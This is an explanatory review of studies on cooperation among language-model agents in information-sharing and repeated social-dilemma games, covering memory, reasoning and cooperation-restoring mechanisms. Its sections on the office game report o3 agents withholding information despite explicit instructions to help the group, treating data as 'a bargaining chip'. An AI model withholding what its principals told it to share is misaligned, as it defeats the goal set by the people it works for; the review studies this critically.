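In the fisheries and public goods games, an agent that helps its group gives up fish, points or tokens, at least in the short run. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested agents that could help without giving anything up. The agents only had to pass on information that teammates needed, and they had explicit instructions to help the group. Several models still did badly, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

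### The task and its ceiling

Ten copies of one model work at a fictional company for twenty rounds. They start with different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces picked at random, so an agent nearly always lacks something that a teammate has. A completed task earns $10,000, and a new one takes its place.

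On its turn, an agent can request pieces of information, send pieces to other agents and submit finished tasks, any number of times. Sending a piece gives the recipient a copy, so the sender loses nothing. A public directory lists which agents hold which pieces. Every agent's prompt includes the goal of maximising "the system's overall revenue" and an instruction to cooperate with the others.

Each agent is instructed to maximise total earnings, W = R_1 + … + R_10, where R_i is what agent i earns from its own tasks. If agent i sends a piece of information to agent j, this can raise R_j, and so W, but doesn't change R_i. An agent that follows the instruction should therefore send it, while an agent that cares only about its own earnings has no direct reason to send it or keep it. Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction-utility gap.

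A simple program measured how much a fully cooperative group could achieve. It requests every missing piece from every holder, answers all requests truthfully and submits each task once it is ready. Requesting and submitting take two rounds, so over ten such cycles, ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the pieces spread over time, so agents sometimes already hold what a new task needs.

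The ceiling of 204 applies only to agents that wait for requests. The rules seem to allow every agent to send everything it has to everyone in the first round. Each agent could then submit two tasks per round from the second round on, for a total of 10 × 2 × 19 = 380. The percentages below therefore compare each model with a sensible routine of asking and answering, not with the best possible play.

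### How eight models did

Each model played five times:

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of the 204-task ceiling | Requests answered truthfully | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
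| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

(The response rate can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that nobody requested. It is also a shaky measure: an appendix gives 15.8% for GPT-4.1-mini in what seem to be the same runs.)

Yadav and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether more capable models cooperate less. They found no significant correlation (0.16, p = 0.71) between models' task totals and their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The o3 model did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini-2.5-Pro, another strong reasoning model, came first.

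With only eight models, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are consistent with a strong relationship in either direction, or none. Capability did not predict performance among these models, but this doesn't show that capability lowers cooperation. Task totals depend on skill as well as helpfulness. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, failed to submit 89% of its ready tasks.

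The ranking mostly stayed the same when Yadav and colleagues changed the number of rounds or agents. With thirty rounds, o3 reached about 25% of the ceiling and Gemini-2.5-Pro about 83%. With twenty agents, they reached 18% and 73%. DeepSeek-R1 was the main exception, since doubling the number of agents didn't increase its output.

### Separating unwillingness from incompetence

An agent may finish few tasks because its teammates won't send it what it needs, or because it asks the wrong agents, forgets to ask, or never submits. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these causes by having a program take over one side of the exchange.

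In one condition, the program requests every missing piece from its holders each round. The agents only have to answer requests and submit their tasks, so a shortfall should reflect unwillingness to share. In the other, the program answers every request truthfully. The agents then only have to ask and submit, so a shortfall should reflect incompetence. The results, as shares of the same ceiling, were:

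| Model | No automation | Automatic requests (tests willingness) | Automatic replies (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
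| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both did poorly without automation, but for different reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily when a program made the requests but did badly even when the program answered every request the model made, so its weakness was in asking and submitting. o3 performed close to the ceiling once the program answered its requests, so it understood the task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini chose not to share, or failed to.

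### Why did o3-mini do worse with automatic requests?

With perfect requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%, and GPT-5-mini's fell by half. Yadav and colleagues don't explain these drops, although perfect requests ought to help a group or at worst make no difference.

In the detailed results, o3-mini answered 76.5% of requests, down from 94.6% without automation, and submitted only 60.7% of its ready tasks, down from 95.4%. Dividing completed tasks by the submission rate suggests that about 58 tasks became ready per run, compared with about 108 without automation. Some of the decline therefore came from agents not receiving the pieces they needed, and some from agents not submitting tasks that were ready. Each unsubmitted task also occupies one of an agent's two places, which keeps a new task from arriving.

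The agents may have had too many requests to handle. In the first round, the program sends each agent requests for about seven pieces of information on average. Without automation, o3-mini's agents sent only about 2.3 messages each per round, counting requests and replies. Agents that don't write their own requests might also lose track of what their tasks need. Nobody has tested either explanation.

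GPT-5-mini's results are even harder to attribute to unwillingness. It answered more requests when the program made them automatically (65.0%, up from 45.4%) but completed half as many tasks. The automatic-request condition must therefore measure something besides willingness, probably including the ability to cope with a crowded inbox.

The competence test has the opposite weakness, because agents don't have to reply to teammates. o3 submitted all its ready tasks in that condition but fewer than half of them in the ordinary game. A model that handles its own tasks well can do much worse when nine teammates are also writing to it.

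### What the agents wrote

The "private thoughts" that each agent recorded every round provide better evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding information, keeping leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything.

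o3 also used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" about 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, though the game had no market. Gemini's agents more often planned to answer requests first, to build goodwill.

The method has several limits:

- A keyword search can't tell what a phrase means in context. A search for "leverage" also picks up an agent that plans to leverage the directory.
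- The answer format puts the private thoughts after the actions and asks the agent to explain its strategy. They may justify a choice that the model has already made.
- Each agent sees its earlier thoughts again in later rounds, so one early remark about bargaining can lead to many more.
- The thoughts don't all seem to come from the runs in the results table. In the runs that Yadav and colleagues searched, o3-mini averaged 27 tasks, not 103.

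Even so, the gap between 39% and zero is unlikely to be an accident. But the same search found signs of deliberate withholding in only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts, even though its groups did very badly in those runs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* says in its plain-language summary that many models refused to help. The evidence for refusal is good for o3, moderate for GPT-5-mini and poor for o3-mini.

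### Withholding without a direct gain

An agent gains nothing by keeping a piece of information to itself, so free-riding for private gain, as in the public goods games, can't explain o3's behaviour. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sharing and withholding. Some other factor must favour withholding, such as a goal of finishing ahead of the other agents or a tendency to treat information as something to trade.

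The set-up may have encouraged both. The prompt includes a board of every agent's revenue, which looks like a league table, and a warning that agents can alter a value before sending it. An altered value halves the revenue from the recipient's task and costs the sender nothing. The game is therefore not quite as free of strategic considerations as Yadav and colleagues describe it.

An agent could also hope to gain indirectly by holding back information to trade, if its teammates send information only in exchange for something. But when two agents each wait for the other to send first, neither gets anything. If o3's agents were bargaining for their own benefit, they did it badly, completing an average of 3.4 tasks each, worth about $34,000, compared with 16.1 tasks, worth $161,000, for Gemini-2.5-Pro's agents.

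o3 shares information well in some other settings. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents different halves of a maze map and had them agree on a route. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88, where 1 means reaching the goal every time. In one example, o3 began by listing everything on its half of the map and asking about the cells it couldn't see. Across 32 models, larger models and those that reason at length tended to do better, with some exceptions.

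The two agents in the maze succeed or fail together, whereas Yadav and colleagues gave each agent its own tasks and its own line on the revenue board. That difference may explain why the o3 agents treated each other as trading partners rather than teammates, though the experiments also differ in group size and many other ways. A direct test would keep the office game and replace the individual tasks with shared ones.

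### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes, one at a time:

- An explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- A sharing bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task.
- Limited visibility hid the revenue board and public system messages, and also the agent's own earlier thoughts.

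| Model | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |

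These are percentage changes in the number of completed tasks, so a weak model can improve by a large percentage and still complete few tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, more than doubled its output under limited visibility, but only from 12 tasks to 25.

Yadav and colleagues argue that protocols help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this argument, since the bonus nearly tripled its output to 100 tasks. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they also class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol's instruction to send whatever others request may have clarified what "cooperate" meant, which would help a model that was willing but had misunderstood. Even for o3, the bonus did more than encourage sharing. With the bonus, o3 answered 69% of requests, up from only 60%, but it submitted 77% of its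 ready tasks, up from 45%.

Limited visibility is the hardest to interpret because it changed several things at once. With the revenue board hidden, o3 gained only about eight tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 lost some, both within the margin of error. If rivalry over the board were o3's main problem, hiding it should have helped a lot.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) also found that a precise instruction worked better than a general appeal to cooperate. Agents had to choose the best of several options. The facts given to every agent favoured a wrong option, but each agent also had facts, given to no other agent, that pointed to the right one. On three such problems, groups of GPT-4.1 agents with cooperative prompts were right 20% to 24% of the time. The figure was 22% when agents were asked to think step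 by step and 47% when they were told to share all their information.

On a larger set of 18 problems, making every agent disclose everything at the start raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 93%. The agents could use the facts but hadn't brought them up. They didn't know that their teammates had different information, so they may not have realised there was anything to share. This can't explain o3's failure to share, because o3 had a directory and explicit requests.

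Developers could also train models to share. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed each agent only part of a table of ratings and had the agents choose the best option. They rewarded each message according to how much it should improve teammates' chances of choosing correctly. If a true rating raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, the reward is one bit per teammate, or two bits in total. They also rewarded requests according to how much a truthful answer would help, and penalized made-up ratings.

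Training improved three small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on all seven collaboration tasks left out of training, and the models disclosed more of their private information. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on a model that bargains as o3 did.

### Understanding and willingness in newer models

The models that Yadav and colleagues tested date from 2025. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, separates understanding from willingness in newer ones, in a game where helping does have a price. An agent can earn 0.35 points by answering a question of its own. Alternatively, it can pay a cost k to discover a danger that threatens another agent, which secures a team reward of 1 point. If the agent's share of that reward is α, helping pays privately only when

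α − k > 0.35.

Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the outcome depended only on this choice, and checked whether each model knew which option gave it the higher payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were right every time, but they acted differently. Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold. Across all decisions where helping left the agent worse off, Opus helped 46.3% of the time and Fable 97.9%. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

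The order reversed when the partners were also models and the agents had to pass on warnings themselves. At a cost of 0.15, Sol paid for the information 98.9% of the time and Fable 5.6%. Fable's teams never succeeded, whatever the information cost. A model's willingness to help in one version of a game was a poor predictor of its behavior in another, even when it understood the payoffs perfectly.

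## Long repeated games, memory and the content of reasoning

Most of the experiments described so far lasted thirty rounds or fewer. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In most of their tests, agents with a long record cooperated less than agents who saw only the last two rounds. In theory, a record of the past should help, because players need to know what their partners did in order to reward cooperation or punish defection.

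### The set-up

Liu and colleagues used seven open models, from Mistral-7B to the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-120B. Two or three copies of one model played together and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round after each one, told agents to maximise their total payoff over the long run, and asked them to write out their reasoning before acting. There were four games:

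- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0.
- The public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 more and the higher claimant loses 2. Undercutting a claim of 5 with a claim of 4 therefore earns 6. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
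- In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection pays 4 each. One player can get 20 by betraying a cooperative partner, while the other does best by matching its partner's choice.

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 25% to 62.5%, depending on the game, so 99% is well above the threshold.

### Cooperation with short and long records

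This table gives the percentage of cooperative choices with 2 visible rounds, then with 80. Each figure averages three runs.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
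| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They call the other ten "memory immune" because cooperation stayed at 95% or above, although Qwen's cooperation rate in the trust game fell to 90% with ten visible rounds. Agents with no record of past rounds mostly cooperated far less, so a little memory increased cooperation before more memory reduced it.

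Larger models were not much better at sustaining cooperation. Cooperation declined in three games with GPT-OSS-120B but in only one with the much smaller Qwen model. With the two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, it declined in seven of eight model-game combinations. This fits the earlier findings about reasoning models, though it covers only two models from one developer.

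In seven of the ten stable combinations, agents cooperated at least 99.8% of the time whenever they could see any history. They had almost no defections to remember, so we can't tell from those games whether the models would forgive one. Qwen in the public goods game is more informative, because 1% to 3% of choices were defections and cooperation continued despite them.

The cooperation rates in the traveler's dilemma also overstate some of the damage. Qwen's agents cooperated only 8% of the time with 80 rounds visible, but still earned 3.97 out of a possible 5 points a round because they had mostly settled on claiming 4.

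Longer records lowered cooperation in other models too. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models at successive stages of training, across 200 rounds. Seeing 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models that had only learned to predict text. The drop was about 8 points after fine-tuning on example answers, and 11 after further training on preferences or rewards.

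Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found that agents cooperated less when they could see even one past encounter with each neighbour. In the study, 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with assigned personalities moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was near. Cooperation fell from 90% with no memory to 26% when agents saw their last encounter with each neighbour, and to 8% when they saw the last three. Without assigned personalities, it fell from 96% to 51%. Agents without memory could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which may be why they cooperated so often.

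### How a single defection can last

Liu and colleagues propose that old defections stay in view and keep provoking retaliation. A defection stays on the record for as many rounds as agents can see, whether that is two or 80. Each retaliation adds another defection to the record, so one chance defection can lead to a long series of retaliations.

A Gemma agent that could see two rounds of the trust game switched to cooperation to break a run of defections, according to its written reasoning. Another Gemma agent, which could see 80 rounds, noted that its partner consistently defected and chose to "maintain the mirroring strategy". In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see 20 rounds decided to contribute only after both other players had contributed together. If all three players adopt that rule, none of them will start contributing.

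A comparison within groups supports this account. In the public goods game, Liu and colleagues grouped one agent that could see 2 rounds of history with two copies of the same model that could see 80. With GPT-OSS-20B, the agent with the shorter record contributed 38% of the time and the other two 5%. With Mistral, the figures were 71% and 49%. All three agents faced the same payoffs and events, so the length of the record must have caused the gap. The gap was much smaller for Gemma and practically absent for both Llama models.

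People also seem to cooperate best with a short record of past rounds. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing, anonymous partners. Before each choice, students saw up to four of their previous rounds with that partner. Cooperation peaked at about 60% with two visible rounds, significantly higher than with none or with four. Students reacted more strongly to a partner's past defections than to past cooperation. Cooperation still ended above 50% with four visible rounds, and the study tested no longer records, so its result only loosely matches what happened to models reading 80 rounds.

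### Replacing the record

A long prompt might harm cooperation simply because models handle long texts badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column below shows the ordinary game with only two visible rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 10 real, 70 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | 2 real rounds only |
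|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 32% | 66% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 12% | 71% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 11% | 46% | 84% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 29% | 33% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 13% | 26% | 36% | 29% |

Prompt length can't explain the collapse, because it was the same in the first four columns. All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with two real rounds alone, so a long record helps if it shows cooperation. In a similar test using the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation was 3% when the invented rounds included defections and 42% when they were all cooperative.

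This test doesn't show that the agents were holding irrational grudges, because a record of 78 cooperative rounds or 78 defections is good evidence of whether a partner is reliable. Each agent may be drawing a fair conclusion about its partner but failing to consider that its partner is drawing the same conclusion about it.

### Removing the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues also ran every game with agents that gave only their action. Averaged over all 28 combinations, cooperation fell from 77% to 50% with written reasoning, and from 75% to 60% without it, as the record grew from 2 rounds to 80. Reasoning made little difference when the record was short, but nearly doubled the decline as the record grew.

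The average hides large differences in both directions. These are some of the largest, all with 80 visible rounds:

| Model and game | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 8% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B, traveler's dilemma | 35% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveler's dilemma | 100% | 67% |
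| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 53% | 0% |

Across the 28 combinations, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7. Without reasoning, some models seem to have followed a fixed habit that works well in some games and badly in others. At nearly every record length, for example, Gemma cooperated almost every time in the traveler's dilemma and never in the public goods game.

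Other results without reasoning were erratic. Mistral's cooperation in the trust game was 61% with 2 visible rounds, 2% with 10 and 73% with 40, and it varied widely between runs. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma fell from 100% with no visible rounds to nearly zero with one or two, although its agents still earned 4 points a round.

The results with exactly three visible rounds may reflect a flaw in the experiment, because the agents may still have been reasoning in those runs. Gemma contributed 79% of the time in the public goods game with three visible rounds, and never at any other length. Several other models' results also shift at three rounds, to about the level they had with reasoning. For example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 61% of the time in the trust game with three visible rounds, and 100% of the time at every other length from 1 to 80.

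In the condition without written reasoning, agents were instructed not to explain themselves, but the two GPT-OSS models are built to reason before they answer and may have done so anyway. That could be why GPT-OSS-120B's public goods contributions collapsed in both conditions, to 4% with written reasoning and 9% without.

### Reasoning about the future

Liu and colleagues suspected that the content of reasoning mattered, so they counted keywords in 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. They used one list of forward-looking terms, such as "future", "long-term" and "reputation", and another of terms about risk and past patterns, such as "betray", "punish" and "consistently". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the keyword matches in the ten stable combinations and 34% in the other eighteen.

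This is weak evidence about causes, because the forward-looking list also includes phrases such as "maintain cooperation", which an agent in a group that already cooperates will naturally write. In a separate count, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer words about cooperation with 80 visible rounds than with 2, and slightly fewer words about threats and betrayal. Its agents mostly stopped discussing cooperation, rather than becoming more openly suspicious.

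Fine-tuning gave a stronger test. The researchers took reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game and selected 1,843 examples that scored highly for forward-looking content. They trained a small set of added weights for Mistral-7B on nearly all of these, holding back 92 to check the training. Mistral was a suitable subject because its cooperation had declined in all four games. With 80 visible rounds, the results were:

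| Game | Original Mistral-7B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding barely changed. But in the traveler's dilemma, agents still kept undercutting each other in 12% to 25% of runs at some record lengths.

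Liu and colleagues selected the training examples for their reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but about 98% ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to cooperate, or even just to pick a particular label, rather than to think ahead. The prompts in the paper's appendix call the cooperative option A0 in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, although the main text describes different labels for the prisoner's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence against simple label copying, because A0 is the lowest claim in that game and Mistral had to pick A3 to cooperate. Training another copy on cooperative examples without the forward-looking reasoning would help separate thinking ahead from a general lesson to cooperate.

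The tuned agents also played only with copies of themselves. An agent that always cooperates does very well in that setting, but a defector could exploit it, and these results don't show whether the tuned model would respond to defection.

The fine-tuning result and the test that removed reasoning together suggest that cooperation depends on whether an agent's reasoning dwells on future rounds or past injuries, as well as on how much it reasons. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, reached a similar view from repeated prisoner's dilemmas with small open models. Their reasoning models gave too much weight to the immediate payoff, while ordinary models often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. A short reminder to maximise the total payoff across rounds made several of the reasoning models reciprocate more. However, such a reminder isn't always enough, since every prompt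 in *The Memory Curse* already set a long-run goal.

Thinking about the future also favours cooperation only when the game is likely to continue. In tournaments described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini models became less cooperative as the chance of the game ending rose. When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, they defected unconditionally. By contrast, OpenAI's models became more likely to return to cooperation when the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, which is hard to explain as planning ahead.

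### Following the reasoning sentence by sentence

The experiments above compare whole games, while *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) looks for the point where a model's reasoning goes wrong. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas against five simple programs. It could see the last ten rounds, and its prompt gave a 70% chance of another round. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured which kind of opponent the model thought it faced and which move it would make.

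| Opponent | Chance of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Chooses at random | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit for tat | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Converting the figures into chances of cooperating shows that, before reasoning, the model would cooperate about 70% of the time with all four programs, whatever they had done. After reasoning, it mostly defected against all four. Reasoning therefore seems to help against every program except tit for tat, because defecting is the best move against the other three. The high score against grim trigger is misleading, because defecting is the best reply only once the model has already defected and set off permanent retaliation.

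Against tit for tat, the mistake greatly reduced a player's expected score. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, so mutual cooperation was worth an expected 10 points over the rest of the game (3/0.3). After a round of mutual defection, a player who cooperated would get 0 in the next round and then expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points from restored cooperation, while one who kept defecting would expect 3.3 (1/0.3).

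In many of these games, the model correctly identified its opponent's strategy and then changed its mind. Of the rounds against tit for tat in which the model ended up with the wrong strategy, 94.6% had the right one earlier in the reasoning. In round ten of one game, the model had settled on tit for tat until it reread its own defection in round three. It abandoned the idea within about eight sentences and then moved towards defecting. As games went on, the model expressed less doubt, whether or not it was right, and its average chance of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

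This is partly because, after ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record looks the same whether the opponent plays tit for tat or always defects, and the model could tell which only by cooperating again. The study tested one mid-sized model against fixed programs, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides read and reinterpret the same record.

The researchers also used a method that estimates which words a model's internal state is leading towards, even if it never writes them. In about 74% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in this readout but not in the written reasoning. Keyword counts like those of Liu and colleagues would miss such concerns.

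## One-shot defection in newer models, and mechanisms that restore cooperation

The studies so far mostly compared models under one set of rules. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules while keeping the models and dilemmas the same. They first recorded how six models played one-shot dilemmas, then added mechanisms that give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

### Six models without a mechanism

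The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning and with none, a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. For each decision, a model gave a probability for each action, and the program sampled one action from those probabilities.

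Without a mechanism, the newer models defected nearly every time, including Gemini with reasoning switched off. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. Its cooperation may have been accidental, since in some of its explanations it identified one action as dominant but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled earnings so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average without a mechanism was 0.07, and GPT-4o probably accounts for nearly all of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the rate of cooperation. The models averaged 1.097, so 9.7% of their choices were cooperative. If GPT-4o, one player in six, made all of those choices,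 it cooperated 58% of the time, which is close to the reported rate. Its own score across the four games was −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, because it cooperated with players that did not cooperate in return.

In 2025, Li and Shirado found that reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones, but here the ordinary models defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning written by earlier models, including those that answer without reasoning first. A model might then have learned that the usual conclusion in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, without needing to work it out.

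The evidence for defection without reasoning comes only from Gemini, because Qwen had to write a chain of thought first. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, but their prompt gave no goal, while CoopEval's prompt instructed each model to maximise its own points. Either the newer model generation or the added goal could explain the difference.

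### How the mechanisms work

All four mechanisms leave the original actions available and add no points to the game.

With repetition, the same players keep meeting and can see their recent rounds. The researchers ran every game for fifteen rounds so that its length didn't depend on luck, and gave later rounds less weight according to the chance of reaching them.

Under the reputation mechanism, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees how that partner recently played against others. A fuller version of this record also covers the earlier games of those other players, and of their partners in turn. In theory, the extra detail helps distinguish punishment from free-riding. Suppose agent A defects against a cooperator, and agent B then punishes A by defecting. B's next partner needs to know about A's earlier defection, or B will look like a free-rider. A rule that works with the fuller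 record is that agents lose their good standing only by defecting against partners in good standing.

Mediation lets players hand over their decision:

1. Each agent proposes a mediator, which is a rule that sets one action for each possible number of players who delegate.
2. The agents see all the proposals and approve as many as they like. The program adopts the one with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.
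3. Each agent either delegates to the winning mediator or chooses its own action.
4. The mediator plays the same action for everyone who delegated.

A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player then earns:

| Player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
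| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner delegates too. But under a rule that makes the mediator cooperate even for a lone delegator, the other player can defect and collect 3 points.

Contracts go through the same proposals and vote, but take effect only if every player signs. For each action, a contract sets a payment that the player either receives from the others or makes to them. Suppose that anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the partner 2 points. Whatever the partner does, a cooperator then earns 2 points and a defector earns 1, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice.

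In these experiments the program enforced the contracts and carried out the mediator's rule. Agents in the real world would need someone they trusted to do both, though repeated play needs no such enforcement.

### What theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem covering all four mechanisms. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. Mediation and contracts let players achieve the preferred outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition, and reputation with the fuller record, do too if another round is likely enough. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody would gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that normal play never reaches.

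The proof uses strategies like grim trigger. With mediation or contracts, each player proposes and approves only a rule that supports cooperation, and defects if a different rule wins.

The paper proves a weaker result for the simpler reputation record and for any record that goes back only a fixed number of rounds. Cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that players would not want to carry out. The repetition and reputation experiments showed only three past rounds, so the weaker result applies to them.

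Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If all other agents defect and refuse to sign anything, a single agent gains nothing by cooperating or signing. The theorem therefore can't predict whether language models will reach the cooperative equilibrium.

### What the mechanisms achieved

These are the average scores for all six models, with the results for each game put on the same 0–1 scale:

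| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
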